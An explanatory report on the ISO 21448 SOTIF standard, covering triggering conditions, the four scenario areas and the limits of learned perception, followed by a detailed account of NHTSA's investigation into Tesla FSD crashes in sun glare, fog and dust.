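# Unknown unsafe scenarios and triggering conditions in automated driving: ISO 21448 applied to learned perception and prediction

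## How ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios, and what a triggering condition is

ISO 21448 is an international safety standard for cars that steer, brake or accelerate by themselves, wholly or in part. It covers situations in which every component works as designed but the car still behaves in a way that can hurt someone. For instance, a working camera can return a nearly useless picture when it points into a low sun. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in June 2022, after a provisional edition in 2019. ISO (2022) defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which include both inadequate specifications and technical limits.

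The car industry already had a standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, which deals with faults. A fault is a defect that makes a component depart from its specification, such as a broken sensor or a corrupted memory cell. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the definitions in ISO 26262 rest on an unstated assumption that a system is safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. This assumption does little harm for an electric window, but it can fail for a car that has to work out from camera images whether the pale shape ahead is sky or the side of a truck, because the design itself may be inadequate for what the car meets.

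The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is mostly clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues problems in cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and assigns them to the two standards by root cause. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures, such as a radar amplifier losing gain, as well as firmware crashes. ISO 21448 covers fog that scatters a laser beam and dirt on a radar's cover, because in these cases the surroundings expose the limits of a working sensor. A few cases can go under either standard, depending on the analysis, such as moisture that enters through a cracked lens and condenses, or a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age.

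ISO 26262 also has a grading scheme that can leave a dangerous function without special safety requirements. Analysts rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), for exposure, roughly how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and for controllability, how well the people involved can avert the harm (C0 to C3). The combination gives an integrity level from A to D or, at the low end, the label QM ("quality management"), which brings no special safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hands-off driving function meant only for motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the car wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the driver the function. They rate the resulting event S2, E2, C2, which gives QM, reasoning that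 the driver is responsible for checking where the car is. Under ISO 21448, the analyst's first screening leaves out exposure and checks only whether severity and controllability are above zero. Both are in this example, so the same function needs an assessment of its residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures.

ISO 21448 covers systems from emergency braking to driverless cars, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, report that UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires auditors to be competent in the standard. Under the German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, complying with the standard is enough to show that a safety assessment meets the state of the art.

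Most of the problems that ISO 21448 addresses start in perception, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position and a speed. A real object missing from the list is a false negative. Prediction uses the list to estimate where each object will go in the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, so the output is often several possible paths with a probability for each. A planner uses these predictions to choose the car's own path.

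The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, that the developers designed the system to work in. A narrow ODD makes the engineering easier, but something has to keep the car inside it. In a conventional car, the driver does this. Koopman and Widen observe that a driverless car has to do it alone, and that it also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event takes it outside its ODD mid-trip.

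### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes the route from a traffic situation to an injury as a chain of causes. The chain begins with a scenario, a sequence of traffic scenes that includes the road, the weather, and the road users and their actions. A triggering condition is a specific condition in the scenario that sets off a reaction in the system. It has this effect only because the system has a functional insufficiency, a weakness that had no effect until then. The reaction leads to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, such as braking hard for no reason, and this creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. When the hazard coincides with circumstances in which it can hurt someone, such as a car following closely, ISO calls the combination a hazardous event. If nobody brings the event under control, the result is harm, meaning injury or damage to people's health.

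A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. In the first kind, the specification is wrong or incomplete. ISO gives the examples of a cruise control that follows too closely because the rule for its following distance is incomplete, and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range, a computer with too little processing power, or brakes with limited stopping ability. The remedy depends on the kind of insufficiency, since a better sensor does not correct a faulty specification.

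ISO illustrates the triggering condition with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception. Neither causes harm alone. A system with a better classifier passes the same sign without braking, and the poor classifier is harmless on a road with no sign positioned to confuse it. A list of triggering conditions therefore has to be drawn up for a particular system, not for cars in general.

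When a triggering condition activates a weakness in a single component, it first produces what ISO calls an output insufficiency, such as a pedestrian missing from the camera's object list. The radar may still report the pedestrian, in which case the car brakes as it should. ISO calls a weakness "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour and "multiple-point" if it does so only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere.

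ISO 21448 distinguishes two ways a driver's misuse can contribute to harm. In direct misuse, the driver supplies a triggering condition, for example by switching on a motorway function in town. In indirect misuse, the driver does not cause the car's error but fails to correct it, for example after falling asleep while supervising the car. In one of the standard's examples, both the car and its safeguard fail. A motorway assistant requires an attentive driver and uses a camera to check for one. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition sends the car onto a wrong path, and another keeps the camera from detecting the inattention.

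Putze and colleagues give a fuller example. An automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof along a winter road. The car's sensors have only a limited ability to observe the load of a vehicle in front. This is a performance insufficiency, and the ice activates it. The car keeps its usual distance, and this omission is already the hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. The hazard is the unadjusted gap, which may last for an hour without consequence. When the ice begins to slide off, the gap and the falling load together make a hazardous event, and if the plates strike the car, they may injure the people in it.

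The same ice can lead to injury through the planner. Suppose the developers poorly specified the evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. The triggering condition is then the falling ice. The car swerves and either endangers a vehicle in the next lane or swings so violently that it endangers its own occupants. People can be injured in a collision with the other vehicle, in a rollover or by oncoming traffic. If a simpler collision-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short to protect the other vehicle, the ice may still hit the car.

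Falling ice is thus the trigger for the planner's weakness, while for the sensors' weakness it is the circumstance that turns an existing hazard into an event. Putze and colleagues also place the hazard early, at the short gap, whereas examples in the standard treat the collision as the hazard. This is useful because the earlier the hazard comes in the chain of events, the more the car can still do about it, such as braking hard in the last second before impact.

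ISO 21448 calls a condition such as ice, snow or low sun a "potential" triggering condition until someone has shown that it affects the car in question. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers can test for such an effect with a commercial tool. For heavy snow at night, the test cases use visibility of at most 500 metres, a reduction factor of 0.8 on asphalt friction, and illuminance below 1 lux. (Heavy snow alone would allow 1 to 2,000 lux, but where two conditions set different limits, the stricter one applies.) The engineers compare the results with the performance of the same function without snow or darkness. If the condition makes a relevant difference, it counts as a triggering condition for that function, and the tests also show at what value it begins to matter.

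### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts every scenario the car can meet within its ODD into one of four areas, based on whether the developers have identified the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering of these areas. The 2022 standard uses "hazardous" where engineers often say "unsafe", with the same meaning here.

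| Area | Identified by the developers | Hazardous behaviour | Instance for a car behind a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Bare roof, dry road, a gap that the tests covered |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Ice on the roof, after an engineer has listed it and before anyone has changed the function |
| 3 | No | Yes | The same ice, before anyone thought of it |
| 4 | No | No | An odd load that nobody imagined and that the car handles correctly |

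The process aims to move scenarios in two steps. Analysis, testing and fleet experience move them from area 3 to area 2, as when somebody notices the ice. Changes to the car then move them from area 2 to area 1, for example a rule that makes the car hang back from trucks in freezing weather. Finding a weakness doesn't reduce crashes until the car is changed. Much of the test driving also moves scenarios from area 4 to area 1, since most of what a test car newly encounters turns out to be harmless. This gives the developers confidence but little else.

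Areas 2 and 3 never become empty. Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing the unknown hazardous category until no unreasonable risk is left, which allows some hazardous scenarios to remain. The risk in these areas has to fall, and it depends on how often scenarios occur as well as how many there are. A scenario that occurs every winter morning can add more risk than a thousand that each occur once a century.

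Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the standard's clauses in order in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Clause 5 covers the specification and design. In clause 6, the developers identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which define how much residual risk they will tolerate. In clause 7, they search systematically for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. If the result is unacceptable, they move to functional modification in clause 8, where they improve a component, restrict the function or hand control back to the driver, then restart the process from the changed specification. Clause 9 covers the test strategy, including validation targets, which are the measurable results that will count as evidence.

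Clause 10 covers testing in known scenarios, with separate tests of sensing, planning and actuation before tests of the whole car. Clause 11 covers testing in unknown scenarios and recommends methods such as exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. In clause 12, the developers put together the argument for release. Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, requires the manufacturer to monitor cars already in customers' hands and check, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

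A draft from the previous year, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), used "Area 2" and "Area 3" in the titles of clauses 10 and 11. The final titles refer only to known and unknown scenarios. The change seems sensible, because a search for unknown scenarios can't be limited to hazardous ones.

Restricting the function is often the easiest remedy under clause 8. If the developers rule out driving in snow, every snowy scenario falls outside the ODD and is removed from the diagram. However, the function may still operate in snow unless the car can detect it. The hands-off function that mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway fails in this way, because it does not recognise that it is outside its ODD. Betschinske and colleagues note that the hazard analysis in clause 6 explicitly extends beyond the ODD.

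Whether a scenario counts as known depends on who is assessing it. One manufacturer may have catalogued ice plates while a competitor has never considered them, so the same winter road is in area 2 for the first company and area 3 for the second. It also depends on how finely the developers describe scenarios. They may have tested snow, darkness and a truck ahead separately but never together. Just thirty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a billion combinations. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues concede that the real world has infinitely many triggering conditions, too many to cover by hand.

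A scenario is "unsafe" only for a particular version of a particular system. A software update can fix the car's behaviour behind icy trucks and make it worse elsewhere, particularly if the update includes a newly trained network, in which every output may have shifted a little. An update can therefore make a scenario in area 1 hazardous. The developers' list will still mark that scenario as safe, so until someone reruns the test, the hazard is unknown, as it is for scenarios in area 3. The design also influences how often a car meets a scenario. Putze and colleagues note that, in the ice example, a truck is more likely to be in front if the system works only in traffic jams, or even if its route planner prefers motorways.

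### Why trained components fail without a fault

According to ISO's introduction to the standard, failures to perceive the surroundings and a lack of robustness to varying inputs are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. Its overview of standards places the insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448. The reason is how trained components are developed.

A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developers run labelled images through it, and a procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs agree well with the labels. After that the weights stay fixed, and the computer in the car repeats the calculation for every new image. No line in the calculation defines a pedestrian. If the training images contained hardly any wheelchair users at dusk, the network will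 still produce an output for one, but there is no rule from which anyone could have worked out that output beforehand. Patel and colleagues distinguish a lack of generalisation, where the system reacts unpredictably to something new, from a lack of robustness, where it treats similar inputs inconsistently. They trace such errors to biased or incomplete data, among other causes. These errors can occur even when every weight is in place and the computer does every multiplication correctly.

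ISO separates functional insufficiencies from the systematic faults covered by ISO 26262 because they need different measures. It grants that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, since these include design errors, and a badly trained network could be considered a design error. A more fundamental reason for the separation is that a fault is a departure from a specification, and nobody has written a detailed enough specification for "recognise every pedestrian". The closest thing to one is the training data, which the network may fit almost perfectly.

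The network's output also doesn't reliably show when it is wrong. A typical classifier's last step divides a total of 100% among its classes, even when the object belongs to none of them, and one class may get nearly all of it. The planner then receives a wrong answer with a high score, in the same format as a right one.

Functional safety often relies on backups, which work well when failures are independent. If two computers break down independently, each once in a thousand trips, both break down on the same trip about once in a million. But two copies of the same network make the same mistake when they process the same image, so a second copy leaves the failure rate at one in a thousand. A useful backup has to work differently. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore require "diverse sensing" for the motorway function, in which satellite positioning, camera and radar together have to confirm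 that the car is where it should be. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors have different weaknesses, and thick fog, for example, impairs both cameras and lidars.

Prediction can fail in the same way. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. It stems from a specification that does not mention that the ODD contains hidden areas with people in them. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. A hand-written program would need a new rule, whereas part of the fix for a trained model is to include hidden areas, labeled as such, in the training set.

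A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS stands for "publicly available specification"), covers requirements of this sort. Titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it supplements the two older standards. It adds a life cycle for the AI component, with safety requirements derived from those of the whole system, and a second life cycle for the datasets, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement on the AI component has to correspond to requirements on the data, and that developers must be able to trace the connection in both directions. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor how the component performs, and a modified component must be approved again before it goes back on the road. The re-approval rule is directly relevant to updates that move a scenario out of area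 1.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine such requirements for their motorway detector as a demonstration. One calls for a confidence score, at least five times a second, that the car is inside its ODD. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and slow down. This threshold helps when the score reflects real uncertainty, but it does not catch errors with a high score, so the requirement for several sensors matters more. The figures are illustrative and not all consistent. One requirement combines 99% accuracy with no more than one false classification in ten hours, but at five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time.

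ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered a vocabulary as the first part of a new 8800 series, along with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which is planned as a full international standard containing the general requirements.

### Definitions that run in a circle

Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", a term on which nearly all the others in the causal chain depend. The diagrams in ISO 21448 present it as behaviour that results when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. But the standard defines both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, and it defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour. These definitions are circular, and because the definition of SOTIF refers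 to hazards and functional insufficiencies, even the aim of the standard lacks a clear definition.

Their repair starts with harm, which is defined independently as injury or damage to health. They define a hazard as any potential source of harm, without mentioning its cause, which is the wording of an older ISO guide. Hazardous behaviour is then behaviour of the function "which can lead to a hazard", and the definitions of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies follow from that without circularity. They also define the occurrence of a triggering condition as the probability of encountering it in operation, and a hazardous event as something that happens at a point in time. Their definition of exposure drops the reference to failure modes, which was left over from ISO 26262 and makes no sense where nothing has failed.

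The meaning of "hazardous behaviour" probably matters little to an engineer looking for ice on trucks, but it matters to anyone counting scenarios, because it decides which ones belong in areas 2 and 3. The repaired definition is consistent but very wide, since a great deal of ordinary driving can lead to a hazard, so test engineers need a numerical threshold. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues count behaviour as hazardous when a safety metric, such as the time left before a collision or the minimum safe distance, leaves a tolerable range. If the developers tighten that range, scenarios move from area 1 to area 2 even though the car has not changed.

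Putze and colleagues also object to the first screening of hazards, the step that flags the motorway function. This step uses only two levels for severity and controllability, zero and above zero, and leaves out exposure. The standard gives no general reason for being coarser here than ISO 26262. Under a literal reading, severity can never be zero, because a hazard by definition can cause harm.

ISO 21448 equates the intended functionality with the specified one, but what engineers write down can differ from what they had in mind, and both can differ from what society wants. Koopman and Widen argue that the standard allows for gaps in the specification and for repeated rounds of experiment to close them, yet presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before the cars go into service. They also doubt that safety should mean only avoiding injuries to people. A robotaxi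 that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of interference by robotaxis. None was shown to have harmed anyone, so such cases fit poorly into a causal chain that has to end in an injury.

ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025, and the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The new edition's scope statement still matches that of 2022, including the exclusion of faults that ISO 26262 covers. The statement contains no definitions, so we can't tell from it whether the new edition will remove the circular definition.

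## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A series of crashes suggests that low sun is probably an actual triggering condition for Tesla's cars, rather than only a potential one. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road and step in when necessary. On 17 October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into crashes of cars that had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four of these crashes, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA has not attributed any of them to a broken camera or computer, so they fall within the scope of ISO 21448. FSD relies on cameras alone, so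 its performance depends heavily on how sunlight and suspended particles affect the camera image.

### How a low sun hides a vehicle

Each pixel in a camera collects light for a fraction of a second and turns it into electric charge. Once the pixel holds as much charge as it can, it is saturated, and more light no longer changes its reading. If readings run from 0 to 4,095, the sky around the sun reads 4,095, and so does the pale roof of a truck in front of that sky. With no difference between the two readings, the edge of the roof disappears from the image.

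A shorter exposure brings the bright sky back within the camera's range. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA accepts that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. But a car driving towards the sun faces the shaded side of everything ahead, and a shorter exposure darkens the shaded back of a vehicle until it is lost in the electronic noise. Cameras made for cars therefore often combine long and short exposures. Good ones cover a brightness range of about a million to one, which prevents much of the saturation.

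Stray light is harder to deal with. Some sunlight bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens or scatters off dust and grease on the windscreen, and spreads a pale haze over the whole image. Suppose one pixel receives 300 photons from the road and its neighbour receives 100 from the shaded bumper of a car. A common measure of contrast divides the difference by the sum, which gives 200/400, or 50%. If stray light adds 2,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 200 but the sum is 4,400, so the contrast drops to 4.5%. Changing the exposure does not help, because it scales the stray light and the light from the scene equally.

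Software can subtract an even veil of glare, but it cannot remove the noise the veil adds. Because photons arrive at random, the typical error in the difference between two photon counts is the square root of their sum. That error is 20 photons without the veil and 66 with it, so the contrast at the bumper's edge falls from ten times the noise to three times. This hardly matters for a car close ahead, because its image covers thousands of pixels and the random errors average out. A car 150 metres away covers far fewer pixels, so glare shortens the distance at which the system can detect a vehicle. In the worst case, the pixels are saturated and glare hides a near car too.

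A detection network gives each candidate object a score and drops those below a threshold. A car with a faint outline tends to get a low score. If the network drops the car, the object list is the same as for an empty road, and nothing in it would make the planner slow down. Video networks can carry an object over from earlier frames, but only for a short time. A vehicle may therefore disappear from the list after the system has tracked it for a while, or may never appear on it.

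### What fog and dust do differently

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between a vehicle and the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Contrast then falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the vehicle's contrast from close up, d is the distance, and β measures how dense the fog is. Visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, is about 3/β. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, so a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast and one 150 metres ahead keeps about 1%. Fog hides distant objects first in every direction, whereas glare is worst towards the sun. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* quotes a driver who reported swerving at the last moment because FSD had failed to slow down in fog for a railway crossing where a train was passing.

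Dust follows the same law, but β can change from one metre to the next. A truck on an unpaved shoulder can raise a cloud that hides the car ahead of the truck but leaves the rest of the picture sharp. The cloud may clear within seconds. Dust also settles on the windscreen and makes later glare worse. When the sun is low behind fog or dust, the particles scatter its light forwards into the lens, adding glare to the effect of the fog or dust itself.

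Fog often gives more warning than glare because it thickens over hundreds of metres, whereas low sun can hit the lens within a second when the road bends or the car leaves a tunnel.

### Detecting the loss of visibility

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car can overcome itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. In the conditions that remain, the car has to detect that its view has deteriorated. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed what the agency calls a degradation detection system for this purpose when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

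Such a detector has to respond to the loss of visibility itself, before any obstacle appears. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over travels 76 metres before braking, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 67. If fog or glare has cut the detection distance to 100 metres, an alert that comes when a stopped car appears is too late for the driver to stop before hitting it.

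Detecting a loss of visibility is difficult because the detector usually works from the same camera images. A blank patch may be fog, a clear sky or the side of a white trailer, and an absence of vehicles may mean that the road is empty. The detector has to rely on indirect signs, such as a growing area of saturated pixels or lane markings that fade out sooner than they should. It is therefore a perception function itself, and it can have false negatives, in which it fails to report a loss of visibility. Tesla's versions appear to be trained classifiers. NHTSA's letter names two, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, the counts of correct and incorrect results, and the threshold at which the classifier reacts.

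Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real cases. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of a thousand, and a detector catches 99% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 99 justified alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers soon learn to ignore a system that is wrong about ten times out of eleven, and if the car brakes at each alarm, the false ones can cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA is asking for a list of all updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, together with any resulting change in false negatives.

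In ISO 21448 terms, a crash of this kind needs several insufficiencies at once. The cameras miss the vehicle, the detector misses the glare, and the driver fails to step in. A low sun can cause the first two failures and contribute to the third, so they are not independent. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Drivers wear sunglasses when the sun is in their eyes, and Digital Trends reports that Tesla's owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate when the driver is wearing them.

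Condensation inside the camera housing can also degrade the image. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it forms between the lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA's first stage was a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million cars. It began with crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing order that requires manufacturers to tell the agency about certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car that killed the pedestrian as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

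On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with a third document of the same title (2026). The upgrade extended the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The number of crashes had grown to nine, with one person killed and one injured, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents that might be related. In 2024 the agency had described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but it now described it as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

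In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency identified more crashes in similar conditions, where the system missed the degradation or left the driver too little time to react. NHTSA says that in each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Either failure would be expected when a video network's input loses contrast. The agency has not published images or sensor logs, so outsiders can't tell how much saturation, stray light or particles contributed to a given crash.

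The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars at the time.

That figure could overstate or understate the update's benefit. "Affected" is weaker than "prevented", and an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds to it. Even if the update had prevented every case it might have affected, it would have made no difference in the other six. But the old detector and the driver both failed in all nine cases, so these cases give no information about near misses that a better detector would have averted. NHTSA remains concerned about the detector "both as originally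 deployed and later updated".

The count of nine crashes is also unreliable. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. There is no public figure for the distance driven with FSD in glare or fog, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

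### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests. In one, NHTSA asks for the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Dust is not on this list, though it appears elsewhere in the letter. If Tesla has neither these measurements nor anything comparable, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from the ideal and explain the basis for that expectation. Anyone could use these distances to calculate a safe speed for a given fog, as in the braking example.

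NHTSA also requires Tesla to list the reduced-visibility conditions that impair the system's ability to find a path, those the system detects while staying engaged, and those that make it hand control back to the driver. For the handovers, Tesla must give the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system detects it, and from detection to the alert and the disengagement. Tesla must also describe any conditions the system cannot detect.

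The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency is demanding the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss. This may be right, but it is a guess based on the title. NHTSA's description is better evidence because the agency has the document.

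NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

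Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The answers on detection distances and on conditions that the system cannot recognise were still due on 12 August. As of 5 December 2026, none of Tesla's answers is known to be public, and there is no sign of a recall or of a decision to close the case. Electrek notes that an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, which would mean this one ends by September 2027.

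Much of the answers may be redacted when they appear. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of them either completely redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep confidential its whole response to a separate inquiry into its Cybercab robotaxi. A guide for emergency crews did become public, and it lists moderate fog among the Cybercab's operating conditions. Because the Cybercab typically has no steering wheel or pedals, alerting a driver would not help, and the car has to slow down or stop by itself when its view deteriorates.

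Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD to selected customers in late 2026. Paul, in *Tesla's FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag*, lists better speed management in poor weather among its improvements. Slowing down is the right response to fog, but the car has to detect the fog first. Nobody has published tests of whether version 15 does this more reliably than the versions in the nine crashes.

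### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Until 2021, Tesla's cars had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. Musk said Tesla removed the radar because "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to talk him out of removing it, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

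More information can make a system worse if the system processes it imperfectly. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by 1 metre and a radar's by 5 metres, independently of each other. Weighting the two optimally for these errors gives a typical error of 0.98 metres, slightly better than the camera alone, but a simple average gives more than 2.5 metres. Musk's claim is therefore plausible for a poor radar combined with imperfect weighting.

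Ordinary car radars did have such weaknesses. They measure distance and speed well but direction poorly, especially vertically, so a sign above the road can look much like a stopped car on it. A system that relies on these echoes brakes for signs, but if developers filter out stationary echoes to prevent this, the radar no longer helps detect stopped cars. A camera-only system avoids this problem.

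Musk also argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. This is a fair argument that light carries the information needed for ordinary driving. It is weaker for glare and fog, because people crash in those conditions too, and a driver facing glare can lower the visor or move their head, which a fixed camera cannot do.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the network works on the sensor's raw readings. A conventional image processor compresses thousands of brightness levels into a few hundred suited to the human eye, which can erase a faint difference between a bumper and the road. Raw readings would preserve that difference, but they would not recover an edge between two saturated pixels or remove the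 noise that stray light adds, so "eliminates" is too strong for the worst glare. The gain in milder glare could still be large. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and a crash-by-crash assessment of whether the capability would have improved detection.

The argument for mixed sensors is that radar has different triggering conditions from a camera. A car radar emits radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which sunlight hardly disturbs. Fog droplets, at around a hundredth of a millimetre, are far too small to scatter these waves much, and so is most airborne dust. Suppose that in severe glare the cameras miss every second vehicle, while the radar misses one in fifty regardless of the sun. Both then miss the same vehicle one time in a hundred. Jalopnik extends the argument to lidar, but that goes too far, because fog scatters lidar's near-infrared light about as strongly as visible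 light.

A second type of sensor also helps detect degradation. When the radar registers a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras do not, the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong. A camera-only system lacks this cross-check. A system with both sensors still needs a degradation detector, though, because the software has to determine when to stop relying on the cameras and use the radar instead.

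Of these crashes, radar would probably have helped most in those where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, since a moving car returns a strong echo. The benefit is less certain for any stationary vehicle and for the pedestrian, whose body would have reflected radio waves only weakly.

Musk and his critics disagree less about radar than their public quarrel suggests. In messages that Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but maintained that no such radar existed. Lambert named some that did, and Musk did not respond on that point. High-resolution imaging radar is now widely available, according to Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach. The case for adding a second type of sensor to handle glare, fog and dust therefore looks stronger than the case against it. Whether adding radar would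 lower the overall crash rate also depends on how often it causes needless braking.

### A known condition in unknown scenarios

Tesla knew that poor visibility could defeat its cameras, and it built a detector for such conditions in 2021, two years before the fatal crash. But a known condition can occur in many scenarios that nobody has examined. An almanac and a map give the sun's direction relative to any road at any minute. In spring, at the latitude of Madrid or New York, the sun takes about 50 minutes to climb the first ten degrees above the horizon. The almanac and map don't give the film of grease on the windscreen, the shine of a wet road, the colour of the vehicle ahead or the effect of a recent software update. The combinations in which FSD would lose track of a vehicle and also fail to detect the glare were largely in area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). Simulated weather can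 cover more combinations than test drives can, if the simulated glare is realistic enough.

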